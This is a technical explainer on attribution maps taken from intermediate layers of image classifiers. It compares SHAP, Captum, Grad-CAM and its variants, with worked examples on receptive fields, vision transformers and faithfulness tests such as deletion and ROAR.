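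The implementations also differ in where they add smoothing noise. SHAP's TensorFlow code adds it to whatever the user passes in. At an intermediate layer, that means the activations, some of which can then become negative, although the preceding rectifier never outputs negative values. SHAP's PyTorch code and Captum add the noise to the image. SHAP's PyTorch example uses a noise setting of 0.5, which is about 11 per cent of the range from black to white, because the inputs have been rescaled to between about −2.1 and 2.6. The example's stated reason for choosing 0.5 is that the inputs run from 0 to 1, which is true only before this rescaling.

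### From activations to a picture

The explainer returns one number for each activation, which makes 128 for each position in the grid. SHAP's plotting function adds up the 128 numbers at each position. It assumes that the channels come last in the array, as they do in Keras. PyTorch puts them before the height and width, so SHAP's PyTorch example rearranges the array before plotting it.

The function then draws the grid of sums over a faint grey copy of the photograph, stretching both to about the same size. Each cell covers 4 by 4 pixels in the Keras version and 2 by 2 in the PyTorch version, but the pixels that influence a cell's sum may lie outside that area. All the maps in a figure share one colour scale, which ends at the 99.9th percentile of the absolute sums. This keeps a few extreme cells from making the rest look pale, but a map with small attributions can still look empty beside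 one with large attributions.

Adding up the channels preserves the total but hides positive and negative attributions that cancel out. If 64 channels at one position have attributions of +0.1 each and the other 64 have −0.1 each, the cell is blank, just like a cell where no channel had any effect. Separate maps of the positive and negative sums would show the difference. Adding up absolute values would also show that the position matters, but not whether it raises or lowers the score.

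The sum for a position also differs from the Shapley value of that position as a single player. Suppose the output is the product of three activations that all go from 0 to 1, and two of them are at the same position. The complete formula gives each activation 1/3, so the picture shows 2/3 at one position and 1/3 at the other. With positions as players, each gets 1/2, because the output is zero if either position is missing. A position can therefore look more important only because the network spreads the evidence there over more channels.

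Since version 0.45.0, according to the SHAP project, the explainer returns a single array for a model with one input and several outputs, with the classes on the last axis, instead of a list with one entry per class. Older plotting code that loops over the result to draw one map per class may now loop over the photographs instead.

### What to report with a map

Sarpong and Commey recommend publishing an attribution map together with the assumptions behind it. They reviewed 105 works and argue that every method of this kind depends on choices that users rarely see. They sort these choices into five types and propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions. Each type corresponds to a question, which for a map of an intermediate layer has a fairly concrete answer:

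| Choice | Question | At an intermediate layer |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | whether an activation takes its value from a background image, independently of the others |
| Reference | What is the comparison? | which background images, how many and how preprocessed |
| Path | What route leads from the reference to the input? | a line between images or between activations |
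| Perturbation distribution | Which nearby inputs count? | the amount of noise, and whether it goes into the image or the activations |
| Conservation rule | What quantity passes back through the network? | none for gradient averages, but DeepLIFT and similar methods need one |

These five choices would not distinguish Captum's formula from SHAP's PyTorch formula. Both use the same background images and the same line between images, and differ only in what they multiply the gradient by. A study that reports "GradientSHAP at layer 7 of VGG-16" leaves even more unspecified, including which layer "layer 7" refers to. Captum's documentation describes its layer function as based on the implementation by SHAP's main author, so readers could easily assume from the shared name that the results are interchangeable.

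A study that shows maps of this kind should therefore also report the library and its version, the formula, and the number of samples. It should give the layer's name and grid size, and state whether the attributions belong to the layer's input or its output. It should also say whether the score is a logit or a probability, and how the picture combines the channels. Finally, it should print the sum of the attributions next to the change in output that the sum is supposed to equal. In the running example, seeing 1/2 beside 1 would alert a reader to SHAP's PyTorch formula even if the study had called it expected gradients.

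## How do these maps relate to Grad-CAM?

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, is a cheaper way to draw a map from an intermediate layer. It takes a single backward pass and needs no background set. Let *A*ᵏₚ be the activation of channel *k* at position *p*, *Z* the number of positions in the grid and *y* the logit. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each channel to get one weight per channel, adds up the weighted channels at every position, and sets negative sums to zero:

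$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_p \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_p}, \qquad M_p = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_p\Bigr).$$

The software then rescales the grid and stretches it over the photograph, so the colours show only the relative size of the values. The formula doesn't guarantee completeness. For many networks, though, Grad-CAM at the last layer differs from exact Shapley values only in that it doesn't subtract a baseline and it discards negative values.

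### Where the two methods meet

ResNets and many other networks end with two simple steps. They average each channel of the last convolutional stage over all positions, which is known as global average pooling, and a linear layer turns the averages into logits. With *w*ₖ as the weight of channel *k* for the chosen class and *b* as a constant, the logit is

$$y = b + \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_p A^k_p.$$

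The logit is therefore a weighted sum of the activations, each with weight *w*ₖ/*Z*. As with any weighted sum, an activation's Shapley value and its integrated gradient both equal its weight times its difference from the background value. Averaging over the background set and adding up the channels gives each position the share

$$\phi_p = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k A^k_p \;-\; \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k \bar{A}^k_p,$$

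where *Ā*ᵏₚ is the average activation over the background images. The gradient is *w*ₖ/*Z* at every position, so Grad-CAM's channel weight is also *w*ₖ/*Z*. The first term is therefore Grad-CAM before it drops the negatives, and the second is the same map averaged over the background images.

Suppose there are two positions, left and right, and two channels, and *w*ₖ/*Z* is 2 for the first channel and −1 for the second. In the photograph, the activations at left and right are 3 and 1 for the first channel, and 0 and 4 for the second. The background averages are 1 and 0 for the first channel, and 0 and 3 for the second.

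| | Left | Right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, negatives kept | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Background average, negatives kept | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Shapley values | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Grad-CAM leaves the right side blank, but that region's Shapley value is positive because the background images contain even stronger evidence against the class there. If the background map is nearly uniform across the grid, subtracting it shifts the zero point but doesn't change how the positions rank.

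These values are exact for a game that replaces absent activations with background values, regardless of the activations still present. If the replacements had to be consistent with the remaining activations, the values could differ even in this case.

Sampling 200 gradients is unnecessary for this kind of network, because the map can be computed from the formula using averages from one forward pass per background image. SHAP's TensorFlow formula and Captum's converge to the same answer. SHAP's PyTorch formula omits the subtraction and converges instead to the average Grad-CAM map of the blended images, with negative values kept.

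The cut has to come directly before the averaging. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, points out that a normalisation step and a rectifier usually lie between the last convolution and the averaging. Swin Transformers use attention instead of convolutions but also average over positions at the end. When Cai moved the cut back to the start of the last block in these models, all but two of the Grad-CAM variants failed to beat random channel weights on the main measures.

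### Why VGG-16 is different

VGG-16 feeds all 25,088 activations from its last grid into three fully connected layers, with rectifiers between them, instead of averaging the grid. This breaks the match in two ways.

One difference is that SHAP maps give each position its own weights, while Grad-CAM averages the gradients across positions to get one weight per channel. Suppose a layer has a single channel with two positions, and the logit is the left activation minus the right one. With activations of 3 and 1 and a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are 3 and −1. But the gradients are +1 and −1, which average to zero, so Grad-CAM produces a blank map.

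The other problem is that the rectifiers make the logit nonlinear in the activations, so the gradient at the photograph may not represent the whole change from the baseline. In the earlier example, the logit is the weaker of two pieces of evidence, whiskers at 1 and an ear at 3. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives the whiskers 1 and the ear 0, whereas the Shapley values are 1/2 each. Both problems arise at an early layer such as the one in SHAP's VGG-16 examples, and there is no reason to expect the SHAP map there to resemble Grad-CAM.

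### What the variants change

HiResCAM deals with the first problem by skipping the spatial average. It multiplies every activation by its own gradient, adds up the channels, and then sets negative sums to zero. LayerCAM also keeps a separate gradient for every position, but it sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying.

XGrad-CAM keeps one weight per channel and derives it from axioms, including a requirement close to completeness. Its weight is an average of the gradients in which positions with larger activations count for more:

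$$\alpha_k = \frac{\sum_p A^k_p\,\partial y/\partial A^k_p}{\sum_p A^k_p}.$$

Each channel's map then has the same total as its activations multiplied by their gradients, but the method spreads that total in proportion to the activations.

The two small examples separate the methods. Each cell gives the left and right values, and the exact values use a baseline of zero.

| Method | Averaging, then linear | Separate weights per position |
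|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 6 and −2 | 3 and −1 |
| Grad-CAM | 6 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| HiResCAM | 6 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| XGrad-CAM | 6 and 0 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| LayerCAM | 6 and 2 | 3 and 0 |

HiResCAM gives the correct attributions in both cases, except that it drops negative values. In the second case, XGrad-CAM gives the correct total but assigns positive attribution to a position that lowers the logit. LayerCAM does this even with the averaging head, because it discards evidence against the class before summing the channels.

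Cai illustrates the consequence with a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. LayerCAM and similar variants highlighted the animals even for "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid and the class whose predicted probability was lowest. Cai concludes that these methods are good at locating objects but unreliable as explanations.

Maps from different families can nevertheless overlap considerably. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* compared the highlighted regions on tissue images across three networks. SHAP and Grad-CAM++, a variant that emphasises positive gradients, had an average Dice score of 0.68, which means that regions of equal size would share 68 per cent of their area. The paper presents this as evidence that both methods find features relevant to the decision. But two methods can also agree because both highlight conspicuous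 tissue, and almost a third of the area still differs.

### Grad-CAM as an approximate Shapley value

Cai offers a more general link to Shapley values. The positions are the players, and removing a position sets all its activations to zero. Cai replaces the rest of the network with its linear approximation at the photograph and proves that HiResCAM gives the Shapley values of the resulting game. Grad-CAM also gives these values if the network is cut just before the averaging step.

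The proof is sound, but it would work for any differentiable function, since the Shapley values of a linear approximation are always gradients times inputs. It doesn't show how accurate the approximation is. For *x*₁*x*₂ at (1, 1), gradient times input gives each feature 1, so the attributions sum to 2, although the output is 1.

Cai's own method, ShapleyCAM, adds a correction from the second derivatives, which requires one more backward pass. The underlying formula gives the correct Shapley values for *x*₁*x*₂, 1/2 for each input, but it gives 0 for both inputs of *x*₁²*x*₂, whose Shapley values are also 1/2 each.

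The correction depends on second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere for the logit of a network built from rectifiers and max pooling, because that logit is piecewise linear. The correction is nonzero in Cai's experiments on ResNets and VGG-16 only because Cai explains the logit plus the log probability, and the softmax is curved. It therefore captures competition between classes rather than interactions in the hidden layers. This fits the small gains on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, where a combined quality score out of 100 rose from 77.10 to 77.22 on ResNet-18 and from 78.14 to 78.25 on VGG-16.

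Cai's result on logits and probabilities is more useful. Before Grad-CAM drops negative values, its map for a class's probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's logit map and each other class's logit map. If "cat" and "dog" are the only classes and each has a probability of 50 per cent, the probability map for "cat" is a quarter of the difference you get by subtracting the "dog" logit map from the "cat" logit map. In the photograph of the two animals, the logit map for "tiger cat" also highlights the boxer dog, but the probability map does not.

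With an averaging head, the logit map gives each position's exact contribution relative to zero activations. The boxer's region therefore did raise the "tiger cat" logit, although Cai treats the highlighted boxer as an error. The probability map instead shows what favours the cat over the dog, and it fails when the network is nearly certain. ResNet-18 gave one photograph of an axolotl a probability within 10⁻¹⁵ of 1, and the gradients of the probability were too small to produce a useful map.

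### Shap-CAM

*Shap-CAM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) estimates Shapley values without gradients. Its players are also the positions of the last convolutional layer, with all channels at a position joining together. It sets absent positions to the average of the feature map, uses the class probability as the payoff, and samples 10,000 random joining orders. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 196 positions, so each photograph requires about two million runs of the later layers.

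If the baseline comes from the photograph itself, a texture that fills the frame evenly gets no credit, just as black fur gets none with a black baseline. When the baseline is each channel's average, a network with an averaging head gives the same probability with every position absent as with every position present. The Shapley values then add up to zero, and the map shows only which positions support the class more than the rest of the photograph does. For the logit of such a network, the map would be Grad-CAM with negatives kept, minus its own average over the grid, with no sampling needed.

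Zheng and colleagues compared the maps on photographs from ImageNet and PASCAL VOC, a collection with 20 categories. They masked each photograph with its map and measured the average drop in the class probability and how often the probability rose. They also measured how much of the map fell inside a box drawn around the object. Score-CAM, one of the other methods compared, weights each channel by the network's output for a masked copy of the image.

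| Measure (per cent) | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Shap-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in probability, ImageNet (lower is better) | 47.8 | 31.5 | 28.0 |
| Photographs whose probability rose, ImageNet | 19.6 | 30.6 | 31.8 |
| Drop in probability, PASCAL VOC (lower is better) | 28.5 | 15.6 | 13.2 |
| Photographs whose probability rose, PASCAL VOC | 21.4 | 28.9 | 32.7 |
| Map inside the box, VGG-16 | 39.95 | 40.10 | 40.45 |
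| Map inside the box, ResNet18 | 40.90 | 40.76 | 41.28 |

Shap-CAM did best on every measure, but Shapley values explain little of its lead over Grad-CAM. On ImageNet, Shap-CAM reduces the drop by 19.8 points compared with Grad-CAM, and Score-CAM, which does not use Shapley values, reduces it by 16.3. The comparison may also disadvantage Grad-CAM, because Zheng and colleagues define it with the gradient of the probability, whereas Cai notes that it normally uses the gradient of the logit. The gains in locating objects are half a point or less.

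In a further test, a small network was trained on CIFAR-10 to classify the images and to imitate a larger network's maps. Its error rate was 6.69 per cent with Shap-CAM maps, 6.86 with Grad-CAM maps and 6.78 with no maps. With Shap-CAM maps it misclassified nine fewer of the 10,000 test images than with no maps, a difference too small to show that Shap-CAM's maps carry better information.

### GRALIS and the linear form of Grad-CAM

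In *GRALIS*, Fanale (2026) tries to bring Grad-CAM, SHAP and integrated gradients under one formula. The main theorem is that any attribution that depends linearly and continuously on a chosen kind of contribution, such as a gradient or a change in output, is a weighted sum or integral of those contributions. For each attribution, the weights are unique once the kind of contribution is fixed.

Grad-CAM has this form only until it drops the negative values. Reversing the sign of the logit should reverse the sign of every attribution, but in the averaging example it changes Grad-CAM's values from 6 and 0 to 0 and 2. This is a good reason to keep the negatives when comparing Grad-CAM with SHAP. But the theorem requires only linearity and continuity, so fitting the formula does not make Grad-CAM complete or make its values Shapley values.

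Fanale also equates the linear form with the first-order Taylor expansion of the logit, position by position. The two are equal for an averaging head but not in general. In the example with separate weights, the expansion gives 3 and −1, while Grad-CAM gives 0 and 0.

The other main result is about conservation error, the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in the score. It applies to GRALIS's own attribution method, not to Grad-CAM. For each coalition, GRALIS moves a feature and the coalition's members together from the baseline to the image and credits the feature with its integrated gradient along that path. It then averages these values over coalitions, using Shapley weights.

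For *x*₁*x*₂ at (1, 1), *x*₁ gets 0 when *x*₂ is absent and 1/2 when it is present, so its average is 1/4. The same holds for *x*₂, so the attributions sum to 1/2, although the output is 1. Fanale proves that the attributions for a product of *d* different features sum to 1/*d* of its value, provided that no feature has an exponent above 1 and the coalitions have ordinary Shapley weights.

The formula is correct, but it measures a completeness gap that GRALIS itself introduces and that ordinary Shapley values and integrated gradients don't have. Fanale acknowledges that moving only the feature being scored would restore completeness, and defends the joint path as a way to capture how features interact. The version used in the experiments also gives more weight to coalitions close to the baseline, which can widen the gap and give unequal shares to features with interchangeable roles in the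 game.

Fanale ran GRALIS on 1,187 microscope images of breast tissue with DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network. The method treated about 25 regions of each image as players and used 30 random orders and their reverses. The sum of the attributions differed from the change in score by about 0.40 on average. Fanale has not worked out how much of this gap comes from the joint path, the extra weighting or sampling error, so the figure does not test the 1/*d* formula. The numerical check of that formula uses a polynomial in three variables, for which the attributions add up to 8.5 instead of 11, as the formula predicts, but DenseNet-121 is not a polynomial of that kind.

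GRALIS's guarantee on numerical error has a similar problem. It assumes that the network's output has three continuous derivatives, but a network with rectifiers lacks even a first derivative at some points. The sampling part of the guarantee does not need this assumption, but it is very loose at 30 samples. At 95 per cent confidence, it allows one region's unnormalised score to be wrong by up to 0.82 times the largest value a single sample could have. Covering all 25 regions at once raises this limit to about four times that value, even though the error can never exceed twice that value.

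Fanale cites mixed performance results from a companion paper. In a test that deletes the top-ranked parts of the image, GRALIS came second of six methods on the breast-tissue images, first on another breast-cancer dataset and last on images of lymph nodes. Fanale suggests that the regions were too large for the cell nuclei that matter in the lymph-node images, but has not tested this by varying the region size. The rankings also don't show that combining coalitions with gradient paths captures information that neither captures alone. Fanale proposes future work to compare the combined method with its two limiting cases.

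## Does a bright spot in a layer's map mean that part of the image?

To draw a map from an intermediate layer, software stretches the layer's grid over the photograph. For a bright cell over a cat's ear to mean that the ear raised the score, the activations in that cell must depend mainly on the pixels beneath it. The attribution formulas do not guarantee this, because they divide the score among activations without regard to which pixels produced them.

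Stretching a map to the size of the image also changes how it looks, because most software interpolates between neighbouring cells. A coarse grid therefore gives smooth blobs whatever the attributions are. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which maps how training images influence predictions, says its deeper maps look smoother because their grids are smaller. In its maps from the last convolutional layer, the brightest areas also spread over more of the image and followed the object less closely.

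### The pixels behind one activation

In a convolutional network, simple arithmetic gives the size of the receptive field. Let *r* be its width in pixels and *s* the distance in pixels between the fields of neighbouring positions. Both start at 1. A 3 by 3 convolution adds 2*s* to *r*. A 2 by 2 pooling step adds *s* to *r* and then doubles *s*.

The first two convolutions of VGG-16 raise *r* to 3 and then 5. Pooling raises *r* to 6 and *s* to 2, so each convolution in the second block adds 4, bringing *r* to 10 and then 14. The second pooling step raises *r* to 16 and *s* to 4. Later convolutions add far more because each pooling step doubles *s*.

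| Stage of VGG-16 | Grid | Pixels beneath a cell | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution of block 2 (SHAP's PyTorch example) | 112 by 112 | 2 by 2 | 10 by 10 |
| Second pooling (SHAP's Keras example) | 56 by 56 | 4 by 4 | 16 by 16 |
| Third pooling | 28 by 28 | 8 by 8 | 44 by 44 |
| Fourth pooling | 14 by 14 | 16 by 16 | 100 by 100 |
| Last convolution | 14 by 14 | 16 by 16 | 196 by 196 |
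| Fifth pooling | 7 by 7 | 32 by 32 | 212 by 212 |

In SHAP's two examples, the pixels that affect a bright cell lie at most 4 or 6 pixels outside it, so stretching the grid to the size of the image causes little error. At the last convolution, they can lie 90 pixels outside the cell in an image 224 pixels wide.

Pixels near the centre of the field matter more because they affect the activation through more routes. With three filters in a row, each 3 pixels wide, the field in one dimension is 7 pixels wide, and its pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes to the activation. If all the weights are equal, the middle pixel has 7 times the influence of an end pixel. In two dimensions, it has 49 times the influence of a corner pixel.

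Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, prove under simplifying assumptions that this influence approaches a bell curve in deep networks. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full field grows in proportion to that number, so the influential part is a smaller share of the field in deeper networks. By the same calculation, if VGG-16 had equal weights and used average pooling, about 95 per cent of the influence on an activation at the last convolution would come from the central 106 of the 196 pixels in each direction. That is still more than six times the width of a cell. Real networks differ from this estimate because training tends to widen the influential region and skip connections narrow it.

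### Highlights over pixels that cannot affect the score

A bright cell can also be wrong in a more basic way, if the network doesn't use the activations there. To test this, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a version of VGG-16 without the last pooling step, which left a final grid of 14 by 14. They fixed at zero all the weights connecting the bottom 9 rows of that grid to the first fully connected layer, so only the top 5 rows can affect the score. The receptive fields of those 5 rows end 54 pixel rows above the bottom of the image, so the lowest 24 per cent of the photograph has no effect on the output. The network still classified 66.5 per cent of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, compared with 71.5 per cent for the same design without the zeroed weights.

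They made two sets of 100 test images, each with an animal in the usable part and another of the same kind in the dead strip. In one set, each image joins two ImageNet photographs. In the other, each image is an AI-generated picture of one animal on top of another. They measured strength as the square root of the sum of squared values, and scored each map by dividing the strength of the dead strip by the strength of the whole map. A correct map scores 0, and a uniformly bright map would score about 49 per cent.

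| Method | Joined photographs (per cent) | Generated images (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Eigen-CAM, which ignores the class score | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Grad-CAM fails here because it gives each channel a single weight, determined by the top five rows, and applies it to the whole channel, including the rows the network doesn't use. An animal in the unused strip activates the same channels as the one above it, so the map highlights it too.

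Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler, untrained network with one convolutional layer, a rectifier, max pooling and one linear layer. All its weights are random, with mean zero and standard deviation τ, except that the linear weights for the lower half of the grid are zero. If the convolution has *V* filters, with *V* above 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at position *p* satisfies

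$$\mathbb{E}[M_p] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m_p\rVert .$$

The grid is *h* by *w* before pooling and *h*′ by *w*′ after it, and ‖*m*ₚ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values in the patch beneath *p*. The same bound holds above and below the cut, so Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image is not black, even in parts the network ignores.

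The theorem is weaker than it may sound. With random weights, the sum at each position is as likely to be negative as positive, and its expected value is positive only because Grad-CAM sets negative sums to zero. A given spot in the unused half is therefore bright in about half of all such networks. The experiment is stronger evidence because it shows the same failure after training.

Gradient-based SHAP avoids this error. The gradient is zero at every activation in the cut rows, so all three of the libraries' formulas assign those activations zero, as HiResCAM does. But when the map is stretched over the image, its dark regions can contain pixels that affect the score. The 9 cut rows cover 144 rows of pixels, and 90 of these still affect the score through the receptive fields of the rows above. After interpolation, HiResCAM's map is blank over 61 per cent of the image, although only 24 per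 cent of the image has no effect on the score.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

People usually apply Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and integrated gradients at the pixels, then conclude that Grad-CAM gives cleaner maps. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) separated the effect of the method from that of the layer by applying each method at the pixels, a middle layer and the final convolutional layer of VGG-11 and ResNet-18.

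The main test joins four photographs of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid. The network classifies each photograph with at least 99 per cent confidence when it is shown alone. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the quarter containing the explained class, so an even spread scores 0.25 and a perfect map scores 1. Each method produced 2,000 maps.

At the pixels, integrated gradients scored close to 0.25, and Grad-CAM's median was lower because its maps followed edges in all four photographs. Both methods scored better at layers closer to the output, and at the final layer integrated gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM. The difference usually seen between the two methods therefore comes largely from the layers at which they are applied.

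This agreement is expected for ResNet-18, because with an averaging head and a zero baseline the two methods differ only in their negative values, which the test ignores. VGG-11 is more informative, but the test slides its fully connected layers across the enlarged grid and averages the results, which evens out some of the differences between positions that cause problems for Grad-CAM.

The grid test can penalize a correct map. If two of the photographs show different breeds of dog, one dog may raise the score for the other's breed, and a map that marks both would be right. Rao and colleagues therefore built a stricter version in which each photograph passes through the network separately and has its own classifier. They also put the same class in two opposite corners. Integrated gradients stayed almost entirely within the correct quarter at every layer. At the final layer, Grad-CAM marked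 both corners, for the same reason that it highlighted the dead strip in the masked network.

In an intermediate version, the convolutions run across the whole grid, but each classifier uses only the positions that correspond to its own photograph. Receptive fields then cross the borders, by up to 59 pixels in VGG-11, yet pixel attributions spilled over only in a small region along the border. This fits the description by Luo and colleagues of pixels near the centre of a receptive field having more influence, and suggests that position in a convolutional layer is a fair but imprecise guide to position in the image.

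Final-layer maps score better partly because they are coarse. When Rao and colleagues blurred integrated-gradients pixel maps with a window 257 pixels wide, the maps scored better than Grad-CAM at the final layer. Blurring lets positive and negative attributions in the same neighbourhood cancel before the test counts the positive ones. It also made the two methods tend to succeed and fail on the same images. With a 129-pixel window, the rank correlation between their scores rose from 0.34 to 0.80 on VGG-11 and from 0.18 to 0.63 on ResNet-18.

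Rao and colleagues extended the comparison to seven convolutional networks and all depths in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023). Integrated gradients improved steadily from the pixels to the final layer, whereas Grad-CAM was poor everywhere except near the end. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network by fixed rules, did well at every depth, but only with rules that favour positive contributions. Those rules can give credit to pixels that have no influence.

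Maps from later layers are tidier partly because they explain less of the network. SHAP's VGG-16 examples use an early layer, so their maps should resemble noisy pixel maps more than Grad-CAM's blobs. However, Rao and colleagues did not test expected gradients, which average over a background set and so may remove some of the noise.

Later studies mostly support the main finding. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) also reports that methods based on backpropagation depend heavily on the chosen layer in VGG-16 and ResNet-18. *Playing the network backward* (2026) examines a test that counts a hit if any of the map's brightest pixels falls on the object. This test favors coarse maps, because hundreds or thousands of their pixels can tie for brightest. Averaging every map over the same 16-pixel cells brought the leading methods' scores closer together.

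Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, repeated the comparison on five networks and counted only the pixels whose rank provably withstands small changes to the image. Integrated gradients computed at the pixel level had almost no such pixels. Every method was more stable at the final layer, but plain gradients, which were among the most stable there, located the right photograph no better than chance. Grad-CAM remained more stable than Grad-CAM++ as the allowed changes grew.

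*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) argues that the choice of layer doesn't matter. It finds that all layers explain the output equally well by its own measure, attribution error, which uses integrated gradients as the standard. Integrated gradients can divide the full change in score at any layer, but that doesn't show whether the layer's grid lines up with the photograph.

### When attention mixes the positions

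A vision transformer cuts the photograph into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, a step called attention adds a weighted mixture of information from all the other tokens to each token, so a token can depend on any pixel from the first layer onwards. To draw a map, software places each token where its patch was in the photograph. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* that this arrangement is only for display. They examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or similar methods to vision transformers and found that most do not fully explain how they adapted the method.

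In practice, tokens keep much of their local content through most of the network. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that transformers preserve the positions of the input, to a degree that depends on how they produce the class score. The last layer can undo this. Many transformers compute the score from an extra class token, which belongs to no patch. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) removed this token from the first 11 layers and then classified photographs from single patch tokens after the last layer. Accuracy averaged 75.75 per cent across the patch tokens, so by then nearly every token held information about the whole image.

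The class token also complicates completeness, because a map of the patches leaves out the token's share of the score. If the classifier uses only this token, that share is the entire score after the last layer, and the token still has a share at earlier layers.

Some patch tokens stop representing their patches well before the last layer. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found that large, well-trained transformers discard the local content of a few tokens and use them to store information about the whole image. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) notes that these tokens have unusually large values and tend to lie in plain background, so a patch of empty sky could be bright in a map because of an animal elsewhere. Adding extra tokens called registers gives the network another place to store this information and makes attention maps cleaner. But registers have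 no position in the image, so any attribution they receive doesn't appear in the map.

In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) split a transformer's activations into simpler features. In one example, a feature they label "despair" was strongest on an irrelevant patch of background, although spilled pills elsewhere in the image had activated it. They found the pills by using a second attribution to trace the feature back to the pixels. To test such traces, they added patches to a blank image in order of importance and measured how quickly the feature's activation recovered. In most layers, it recovered faster when they ranked patches by the trace than when they ranked them by the feature's strength at each patch. The best tracing method was a version of LRP adapted to attention, and integrated gradients came close to it.

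## Do the maps match what the network uses?

An attribution map can line up with the photograph and still attribute the network's score to pixels that hardly affect it. Faithfulness is how well a map matches what the network uses. It is hard to measure because nobody knows the correct map for a trained network, so researchers test maps indirectly, for instance by deleting the highest-ranked pixels or comparing the map with the object's outline. Studies from 2018 to 2023 introduced many of these tests and found some of their flaws, and two comparisons from 2026 give newer figures for gradient methods.

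### Networks with a known answer

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set a network's weights by hand, so they knew its correct attributions. The network finds the most common colour among patches on a dark grey background. Its first layers detect a few chosen colours, later layers count the pixels of each colour, and the count is that colour's logit. Every pixel in a patch therefore matters equally. After the softmax, pixels of other colours lower the class's probability, so the correct map also has negative values.

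A trained network may ignore features its designers meant it to use, so designing only the data would not have been enough. In one demonstration, the class depended on objects in the centre and at the edge of the image, but a trained network reached 100 per cent accuracy while ignoring the ones in the centre.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much of each map's attribution fell on relevant pixels and how fully the map covered those pixels. They combined these into a score between 0 and 1, with a pass mark of 0.5. Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline but passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a grey with a brightness of 20 out of 255 that looks almost black to a person.

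This result reflects the choice of baseline more than the integral. The correct map uses the grey background to represent the absence of any feature, whereas a black baseline compares the image with an input the network was never designed to process. Photographs usually have no true background colour to use as a baseline.

DeepSHAP passed when the score ignored signs but failed when the score counted positive and negative attributions separately. It found the patches but gave some of their pixels the wrong sign. On photographs classified by VGG-16, it also gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour, although the correct signs for those photographs are unknown.

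A hand-built network can respond more abruptly than trained networks tend to, and gradient methods can miss abrupt changes. One of the example detectors responds only to orange with red, green and blue values of 255, 127 and 0, and the three values together must be less than one unit off. If a background pixel's colour values move in a straight line to this orange, the detector's output stays at zero for 99.7 per cent of the way, so gradients sampled at random points along the line would usually miss the change.

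### Deleting pixels, inserting them and retraining

Deletion tests, like those used earlier to compare baselines, remove the highest-ranked pixels first and measure how quickly the class score falls. Insertion tests add pixels in the same order to an empty or blurred image. Both work on any trained network and need no labels.

Even exact Shapley values can do badly on these tests. Suppose a cat's two ears and its whiskers are the only relevant patches. Either ear alone adds 6 to the logit, the second ear adds nothing, and the whiskers always add 2. The Shapley values are 3 for each ear and 2 for the whiskers. A deletion test therefore removes an ear first, which leaves the logit at 8, although removing the whiskers first would lower it to 6. The insertion test adds both ears before the whiskers, so it reaches 8 in three steps when two would do. A poor result can therefore mean that the network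 has two copies of the same evidence.

Deletion also creates images unlike any the network saw in training, so the score may fall even if the deleted pixels were unimportant. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect with a second version of their network, which reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colours. They ranked attribution methods by each test and compared each ranking with the one based on the correct maps. Sensitivity-N, the third test, removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the change in score correlates with the sum of their attributions.

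| Test | Rank correlation, unfamiliar colours have no effect | Rank correlation, unfamiliar colours disturb the output |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

These figures are rough because only a few methods were ranked. Still, insertion was a weak guide at best, and it was useless when unfamiliar colours disturbed the network.

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR (remove and retrain). It blanks out the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures how much accuracy drops. Because the new network is trained with blanked-out pixels, they are no longer unfamiliar input when it is tested. Hooker and colleagues found that integrated gradients and several other popular methods ranked pixels no better than chance.

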